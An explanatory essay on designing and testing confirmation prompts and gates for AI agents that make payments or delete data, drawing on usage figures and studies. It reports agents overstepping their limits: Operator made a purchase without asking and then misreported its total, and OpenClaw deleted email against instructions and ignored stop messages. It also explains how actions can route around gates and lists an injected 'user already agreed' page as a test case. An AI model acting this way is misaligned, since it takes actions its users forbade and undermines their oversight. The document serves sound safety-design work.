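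The drop fits habituation, but 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early on, so something else must explain most of the failures. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Shell commands are also hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effect clear. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" does not show what the script will do. "Pay €420 to Norda" is much easier to judge, so users would probably catch more errors in prompts like this than the testers caught in shell commands.

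### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful user would also approve, so the high approval rates don't show that few users read the prompts.

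If users never refuse a correct action, the approval rate is 1 − *e* × *c*, where *e* is the share of actions that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong actions that users catch. When 2 per cent of actions are wrong, users who catch 80 per cent of them approve 98.4 per cent of requests, and users who catch 20 per cent approve 99.6 per cent. The first group catches four times as many errors, but the approval rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points. An approval rate of 97 per cent could come from users who catch every error of an agent that is wrong 3 per cent of the time, or from users who catch 20 per cent of the errors of an agent that is wrong 15 per cent of the time.

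Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. However, a plan is a draft that people expect to revise, so they may reject it for reasons that would not apply to a single command.

Changes over time are more informative, though they also have more than one explanation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

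Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But the same pattern would appear if the agents' code had improved, since good code needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that the rise in approval could be rational. The pairs who arranged cards for Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also had good reason to check less over time.

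Evidence from users suggests that both processes occur. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users used automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them seem to have switched from answering prompts to watching the work. Watching is suitable when a programmer can restore the code, but a traveller can't interrupt a payment that has already gone through.

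### The price of a careless yes

The break-even rule shows how much attention matters. With a 2 per cent error rate and a question that costs €0.08, asking is worthwhile when the loss exceeds the amounts in the table below. The last column shows the average loss per €420 booking that remains when the agent asks.

| Share of errors the user catches | Smallest loss worth asking about | Loss that remains on the €420 fare |
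|---|---|---|
| 80% | about €5 | €1.68 |
| 20% | about €21 | €6.72 |
| 5% | about €83 | €7.98 |

At 5 per cent, asking about the fare removes almost none of the €8.40 that the agent's errors would cost without a question.

Questions that look worthwhile on their own can therefore do harm together. Suppose an agent asks about ten €6 extras during a booking. At 80 per cent, each question saves slightly more than it costs, for a total net saving of about €0.13. That saving is lost if the questions make the user even 1.5 percentage points less likely to catch an error in the €420 question. The size of this effect in real bookings is unknown, but the testers' catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points over a long session, so designers should drop questions that only just break even.

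### Asking less often

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the main ways of reducing confirmation prompts. The agent can ask once about a whole plan, remember a permission permanently, work freely inside a sandbox (a closed environment where it can do little damage), or have software assess each action and ask only about risky ones. Only the last method seemed likely to combine few interruptions with good security, and it was also the only one the paper did not find in any product.

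Claude Code's auto mode now does something similar. A classifier checks actions that could do damage, and if it blocks one, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it had let through. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, so these figures need independent replication.

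An earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified a vague request, or an earlier approval of something similar, as consent. The same mistake would let an agent pay a fare because the user had approved a different one the day before. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

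### One question for a batch

Grouping several actions into one question saves time and may also keep users attentive. If each of ten actions has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, users should answer "no" to a question about one action one time in 50, but to a question about all ten almost one time in five. Users who regularly find something to correct have more reason to keep reading the questions. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans is consistent with this, though it doesn't prove it.

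A batch works best when its items belong to one decision, as with buying the Saturday ticket and cancelling Friday's. If the agent adds a hotel, a taxi and a change to a dinner reservation, the question exceeds the suggested limit of three or four new values. A batch also can't cover details the agent doesn't have yet. If the user approves the whole plan before the agent has searched for flights, the agent still has to ask about the €420.

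### Spending limits and standing permissions

A standing permission lets the system act without asking, so its scope must exclude actions the user would have refused. Programmers who write their own tend to make them very broad. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Offering an "always allow" button in the middle of a task encourages broad permissions, because the user wants to continue and can't foresee what else the rule will cover.

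A spending limit is easier to understand, and it limits losses even if nobody is watching the agent. It needs a total as well as a maximum per purchase. An agent that may spend up to €20 at a time without asking could make 40 purchases of €19 and spend €760. The break-even rule can set the maximum per purchase, and the total should be what the user could lose in a month without serious harm. For travel extras, a user might allow up to €20 per purchase and €60 per trip, only from the airline, until the return date. Signed payment mandates can enforce such limits outside the agent.

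There is little direct evidence on how well people choose these limits, so it is safer to start low. The agent shouldn't propose a higher limit just because the user has said yes twenty times in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or deadlines, not a preference for less control. A better basis for raising the limit is a record of purchases that the user kept and didn't dispute.

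### More effort for rare, large losses

A designer can make the few remaining questions harder to approve by reflex. In *Harder to Ignore?*, more people noticed the changed text when they had to wait before dismissing the pop-up, but repetition still made some of the designs less effective. In the two designs that made people interact with the changed text itself, heavy repetition did not reduce the share who responded. These experiments were artificial and tested whether people noticed a change, not whether they could judge a purchase.

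The user therefore has to enter the value that is most likely to be wrong. For the flight request, the screen could ask the user to pick the travel date from a calendar before the payment button becomes active. If the user picks 10 October and the frozen call contains 17 October, the program can stop the booking even if the user never notices the difference. Typing "420" before paying would draw attention to the fare but would not catch the wrong date.

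Suppose this step takes another 15 seconds and raises the share of errors caught from 20 to 80 per cent. The extra time costs €0.08, and the average loss on a €420 booking falls by €5.04. The same step for a €12 bag would save an average of only €0.14, and users who had to do it for every bag would soon do it without thinking.

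## Making sure the agent asks, and testing whether asking works

A telephone system asked for confirmation whenever its dialogue program reached the step where a programmer had put the question. An agent's instructions and training only make it likely to ask, so it sometimes makes the purchase without asking. Even a well-worded question about the €420 fare can't protect the user if the agent skips it.

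### Two agents that didn't ask

In the Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator in February 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart, a delivery service where he was logged in and had a saved credit card. He left his computer, and a few minutes later his card app alerted him to a $31.43 purchase, of which $13.19 was for the eggs and the rest for a tip and fees.

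Operator had never asked for approval. It reported the purchase afterwards, but gave the wrong total, $19.68. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The details come from one user's reconstruction, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, which dates the purchase to 7 February, lists no other report. However, OpenAI's admission confirms that Operator made the purchase without asking.

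A year later, OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting without her approval (Willison, 2026, reproduces her posts). Between 6.01 and 6.03 p.m. she sent three messages telling it to stop, but it kept deleting until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

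Accounts differ on how much email Yue lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue's screenshot includes a plan to trash every email older than 15 February except those on a keep list, which fits a large partial deletion better than the loss of the whole inbox.

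Yue blamed compaction, in which a program shortens the earlier part of a conversation when it grows too long for the model. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction disappeared. This explanation is plausible, but it is her own. She had also tried to delete every "be proactive" line from the agent's configuration files beforehand, and said she might have missed one.

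Compaction also wouldn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. A stop command has to reach the program that runs the agent's actions, because a model can fail to follow a message as easily as an instruction. Afterwards, the agent apologised and wrote a rule into its memory requiring explicit approval. That rule has the same weakness as the instruction that failed, because it is also text that the model may not follow.

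### How often models check without being told

Language models don't check their understanding as often as people do. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, language teaching and requests for charity donations. At each of the expert's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message based on the conversation so far. GPT-4 then counted the grounding acts (clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements) in the human and GPT-3.5 messages.

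Shaikh and colleagues found that the model's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, such as a clarifying question. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8 per cent of their messages and the model in 0.6 per cent. In the emotional support conversations, the model never asked for clarification. When they compared versions of a model at different stages of training, they found that learning to follow instructions did not improve grounding, and that training on people's preferences between answers made it worse.

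Adding a prompt to encourage grounding in the support conversations raised follow-up questions from 11 to 42 per cent of the model's messages, well above the human rate of 28 per cent. Clarifying questions rose only from zero to 1.2 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for people. The model's clarifying questions came at the same points as people's no more often than chance would predict.

Those models are now old, and later findings are mixed. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) extended the method to grounding acts by users as well as models. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) cites studies in which models rarely started repairs themselves and asked for clarification in different patterns than people do. But *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that models sometimes ask a targeted question about an ambiguous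 building instruction, while people rarely question such ambiguities directly.

None of these conversations ended in a payment or deletion. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested a case much closer to the flight request. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's reservation, but two reservations match. The cancellation is irreversible, and the prompt states only the agent's role. They ran 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table shows how often the agents acted without asking.

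| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most earlier agents could report the count when Zhao and colleagues asked about it separately, so they had the information but acted anyway. The newest models looked up the second record whenever the search results included it in the count, but they were no more cautious than the earlier agents when the results gave no sign of it. If a lookup tool returns only one of two Friday bookings, a designer can't rely on even the best model to ask which one the user means, so the tool should return every match.

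The experiment tested whether agents notice when it is unclear which record the user means. Zhao and colleagues treated acting on the only match as correct, so their results don't show whether the newest models would ask about a fare the user had never seen.

### Four ways to make an agent ask

A designer can put an instruction in the prompt, train the model to ask, have a second model check its calls, or build a confirmation gate, which is code outside the model that holds a call until the user approves it.

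| Method | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nothing, though it makes asking more likely | The model ignores it, or compaction removes it |
| Training | Nothing, though the habit can survive a lost instruction | The model misses some of the actions it should ask about |
| Second model | A check of every call sent to it | The checker makes a wrong judgement |
| Gate in code | No call on its list runs without a recorded yes | The action takes another route, or someone has switched the gate off |

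An instruction is easy to add and can work well. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, one line limiting the agent to what the user's words authorised cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54 to 9 per cent when the search count included a second match. But it also lowered the rate by more than 20 percentage points for most agents when there was only one match and they could safely have gone ahead. The line made the agents more cautious in general, so users would see extra questions or unfinished tasks.

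The best published figures on training are for Operator. OpenAI tested it, with its safeguards in place, on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, it asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases that needed it, and in the rest it failed to ask, as it did with the egg purchase. Operator was also prompted to ask, so the figure probably reflects both the prompt and the training.

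OpenAI also reports in the system card that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by approximately 90 per cent. The starting point was the 13 errors in 100 tasks without safeguards. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of errors with confirmations or explain how it calculated the reduction. The figure describes risk, so it doesn't mean that Operator made 90 per cent fewer mistakes.

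It also seems to assume very attentive users. If the agent asks 92 per cent of the time, users would have to catch about 98 per cent of the errors it asks about to prevent 90 per cent of the harm (0.92 × 0.98 = 0.90). Users who catch 80 per cent would prevent about 74 per cent of the harm, and those who catch 20 per cent would prevent about 18 per cent. These estimates treat all errors as equally harmful and equally likely to trigger a question.

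### What a second model costs

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what happens when a model checks each step before it runs. They used τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark on which POLAR was tested, with 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks. Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4-9B, did every task in three arrangements:

1. **No checker.** The model made its calls directly.
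2. **General checker.** The same model also played a planner and a checker, which could reject a call and explain why.
3. **Checker with rules.** The checker's prompt also contained the company's procedures, such as verifying the customer's identity.

With three runs of each task, there were 2,970 conversations. Sah and colleagues counted all successes and, separately, the "safe" ones, in which the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

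| Model and domain | Success: none / general / rules | Safe success: none / general / rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, airline | 22.7 / 25.3 / 23.3% | 0.0 / 0.7 / 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, shop | 21.2 / 20.0 / 21.5% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 26.0 / 25.3% | 0.7 / 5.3 / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 / 5.5 / 5.5% | 2.6 / 4.4 / 2.9% |

Checking barely changed task success. The differences ranged from a loss of 3.4 percentage points to a gain of 2.6, and most could easily be due to chance. But setups with a checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which makes an agent slower and more expensive.

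The checker intercepted up to 94 per cent of the calls that broke a rule, but the rate of safe success stayed very low. After a rejection, the models rarely found an acceptable way to finish the task. Most violations were unrelated to confirmation. The models often invented customer or order numbers, and in one case looked up an account under "John Doe, 12345" after the customer declined to identify himself.

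Missing confirmations were a smaller problem. In the airline tasks, gpt-oss-20b carried out an irreversible transaction without an explicit yes in 10.7 per cent of conversations and GLM-4-9B in 20.7 per cent. In the shop tasks, the rates were 0 and 0.6 per cent. Sah and colleagues give these rates for all three arrangements combined, so we can't tell how many missing confirmations the checker prevented.

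The study's design limits what a developer can conclude about using a second model as a checker. The checker was a copy of the model it checked, so the two probably shared many blind spots. After three rejections in a row, which happened in only 28 conversations, the program carried out the last proposal anyway. A booking agent should stop at that point instead. Stronger models may also recover better from a rejection.

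### What a gate can and can't hold back

A gate checks whether the user has approved the frozen call and blocks the call if they haven't. It doesn't need to judge whether the agent is right. If the agent has forgotten to ask, the gate can prompt the user itself. If such a gate had covered Yue's deletions, the loss of her instruction would only have led to some unexpected questions.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a gate of this kind for commands that the agent runs on the user's computer. The program compares each command with a list of permitted ones and can ask the user about the rest. By default, it blocks the command if it can't reach the user. It also blocks a command that has changed since the user approved it. But owners can switch the prompts off, and Yue doesn't say in the quoted posts how she had set hers.

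A list of permitted commands can allow more than the owner intends. Yue's agent searched her email with a program called "gog". If an owner permits that program by name so that the agent can search without asking, and the program can also delete messages, the gate will let deletions through too. OpenClaw lets owners limit an entry to particular arguments, so that the agent can search freely but must ask before deleting. For the flight request, the gate should likewise distinguish searching the airline's system from cancelling a flight, even if both use the same tool.

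Some actions bypass the gate and so don't trigger a request for confirmation. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a grading program that sends marks straight to the university's course website. That request isn't a tool call, so the agent's permission rules don't apply to it. An agent that can write and run its own scripts could send requests to an airline the same way.

Browser agents are harder to control because their calls are mostly clicks and keystrokes. A simple gate can't easily distinguish the click that bought Fowler's eggs from the click that opened the shop. The program would have to recognise the order button from the page, and it could be wrong. Operator did have one safeguard of this type, which paused it on sites such as email services when the user became inactive or left the page. Fowler's purchase still went through while he was away from his computer.

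It is safer to put the approval step before something the purchase requires, such as the card details. The program can withhold these from the agent until the user approves the amount, but this works only if the shop has no saved card. Protocols such as CHEQ and AP2 go further by making the seller wait for a signed approval.

These methods work best together. An instruction lets the agent ask at a natural point in the conversation, and the gate holds the call if the agent hasn't asked. Some agents will probably still get stuck when a call is held, as the small models did after a rejection. The program can reduce this risk by telling the agent exactly why the call is waiting and that it shouldn't look for another way to carry it out.

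### Four measures

To find out whether confirmation works, a designer needs to measure both the agent's behaviour and the user's.

| Measure | What to count | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed commits | Commits without a valid earlier yes, as a share of all commits | Program log |
| Needless questions | Questions about calls that didn't need one, per completed task | Program log and the designer's list of calls |
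| Planted errors caught | Deliberately wrong confirmations that users refuse or correct, as a share of those shown | Test with people |
| Time added | Task time with confirmations minus task time without them | Timed sessions |

Any one of these measures is easy to improve at the expense of another. An agent that asks before every click makes no unconfirmed commits but asks many needless questions. The card gives OpenAI's 92 per cent without a rate of unnecessary confirmations. An agent that never books anything would score perfectly on the top two rows, so the designer should also report how many tasks the agent completes.

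Telephone researchers often combined such measures into one score. The best-known method is PARADISE, which Marilyn Walker and colleagues published in 1997:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ *w*ᵢ × N(*c*ᵢ)

κ measures how well the details the system recorded match the correct ones, after allowing for chance. Each *c*ᵢ is a quantity to be minimized, such as the number of turns or the length of the call. N puts the measures on a common scale, and the weights α and *w*ᵢ come from a regression on users' satisfaction ratings. After changing the wording of a question, a designer can use such a score to see whether users like the new version.

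An average score that combines speed and user satisfaction is a poor test of whether an agent may spend money. A rare unconfirmed payment barely changes the average, and a user who hasn't yet noticed a wrong date may give the agent top marks. Evaluations therefore need a separate limit on consequential actions taken without confirmation, which high scores for speed and satisfaction can't offset.

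### What τ-bench leaves out

τ-bench looks like a ready-made test of confirmation. Its written policy tells the agent to summarise any change to the company's database and obtain an explicit yes before making it.

The benchmark's scoring doesn't check whether the user said yes. According to Sah and colleagues, an agent gets full marks if the final state of the database is correct, and no marks otherwise. An agent that cancels the right booking without asking therefore scores the same as one that asks first. Sah and colleagues had to write a separate program to search the conversation logs for missing confirmations, and any developer who uses the benchmark to test whether agents ask has to do the same.

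*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) prompts a language model to mark an agent down for making a risky call without seeking permission, according to how likely and severe the harm is. This can catch risky actions that nobody listed in advance. For payments and cancellations, which a designer can list, a program that compares commits with recorded approvals is more reliable.

Simulated customers are useful for testing whether the agent asks, but only people can show whether asking works. A simulator that always says yes will approve a flight in the wrong week, so the test can't show whether the question would have helped a person notice the mistake. One that checks every value against its instructions will catch errors that a hurried traveller would miss. Simulators also answer instantly and never get tired of questions.

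A small change to the benchmark's data can also reveal failures that the standard tasks miss. Zhao and colleagues added a second shop customer with the same name and postcode as the one making the request. When the lookup returned the added customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also required a matching street, task completion stayed close to its original level, as long as customers knew their street and gave it truthfully.

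### Running the trials

The agent should be tested in a copy of the airline's system, where it can book and cancel without spending money. Ordinary requests aren't enough. Yue's agent behaved well for weeks because her test inbox never triggered compaction. The trials should therefore include:

- a request only to find the cheapest Saturday flight, with a saved card on the site;
- a conversation long enough for compaction to remove the original instruction;
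- two Friday bookings and a lookup that returns only one;
- a fare that rises after the user says yes;
- a web page whose text claims that the user has already agreed.

The log should record attempted actions as well as completed ones. If the agent tries to pay without asking in 30 of 300 trials and the gate stops it every time, no money is lost, but only because of the gate. A designer who looked only at completed payments would miss this and might later give the agent a tool that the gate doesn't cover.

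The developer should also test the gate without the model, by checking that it refuses calls with no approval, an expired approval, an approval that has already been used, or an approval for a different date. Because the gate is ordinary code, a few well-chosen cases and a careful reading of the program are better evidence that it works than thousands of conversations. The developer still needs to test conversations to find ways around the gate.

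Without a gate, the only evidence is how often the agent fails, and a clean record can be misleading. Suppose the agent makes 300 bookings with no unconfirmed commit. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

An agent that acts without a yes 1 per cent of the time would still pass 300 tests in a row about one time in 20. After 300 successes, the designer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. An agent that makes 10,000 bookings a month could still make up to 100 of them without a yes. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

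Whether an agent can acceptably skip the question in 1 per cent of bookings depends on how much an unwanted booking costs. If one user in four would have refused the €420 fare, the skipped questions cost users an average of €1.05 across all bookings, about 13 times the assumed cost of asking.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running ten requests 30 times each provides much less evidence about new requests than running 300 different ones. Trials with short conversations would not have revealed the failure that Yue suspected, however many were run.

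### Planting errors

The test with people measures whether they notice errors once the agent has asked. Participants say which trip they want, and the test program sometimes prepares a different one. It might change 10 October to 17 October in both the call and the question, raise the fare above the agreed limit, or swap the passenger. Participants who then press the payment button have missed the error.

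Each participant should answer several correct confirmations before the planted incorrect one, because attention falls with repetition. They shouldn't know which confirmation is wrong, or they will read it more carefully than real travellers do. They should also have something to lose, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. For example, they could keep part of a travel budget only if they end up with the right ticket.

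*Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that answering clarifying questions can make users feel understood, so that they check the agent's next answer less carefully. A designer can test this hypothesis by having only half of the participants choose between the morning and afternoon flights before the final question. If that half misses more planted errors, the designer should make the date and fare stand out more in the final question.

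Small tests give only rough estimates. If 40 of 50 participants catch the error, the catch rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. To distinguish a question that helps people catch 80 per cent of errors from one that helps them catch 60 per cent, a designer needs roughly 80 people for each version.

The designer can use the same sessions to measure how much time confirmation adds. Time spent reading and answering should be recorded separately from time spent waiting for an absent user, because better wording can shorten only the reading and answering. The designer should report the slowest reply times as well as the median, because the median alone doesn't show them.

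The designer can then replace the assumptions in the break-even rule with these results. Suppose people take 25 seconds to answer and catch 55 per cent of planted errors. If their time is valued at €20 an hour and the error rate is 2 per cent, the smallest loss that justifies a question rises from about €5 to about €13. The agent should still ask about the €420 fare, but it could stop asking about a €12 bag if the user has already allowed small extras.
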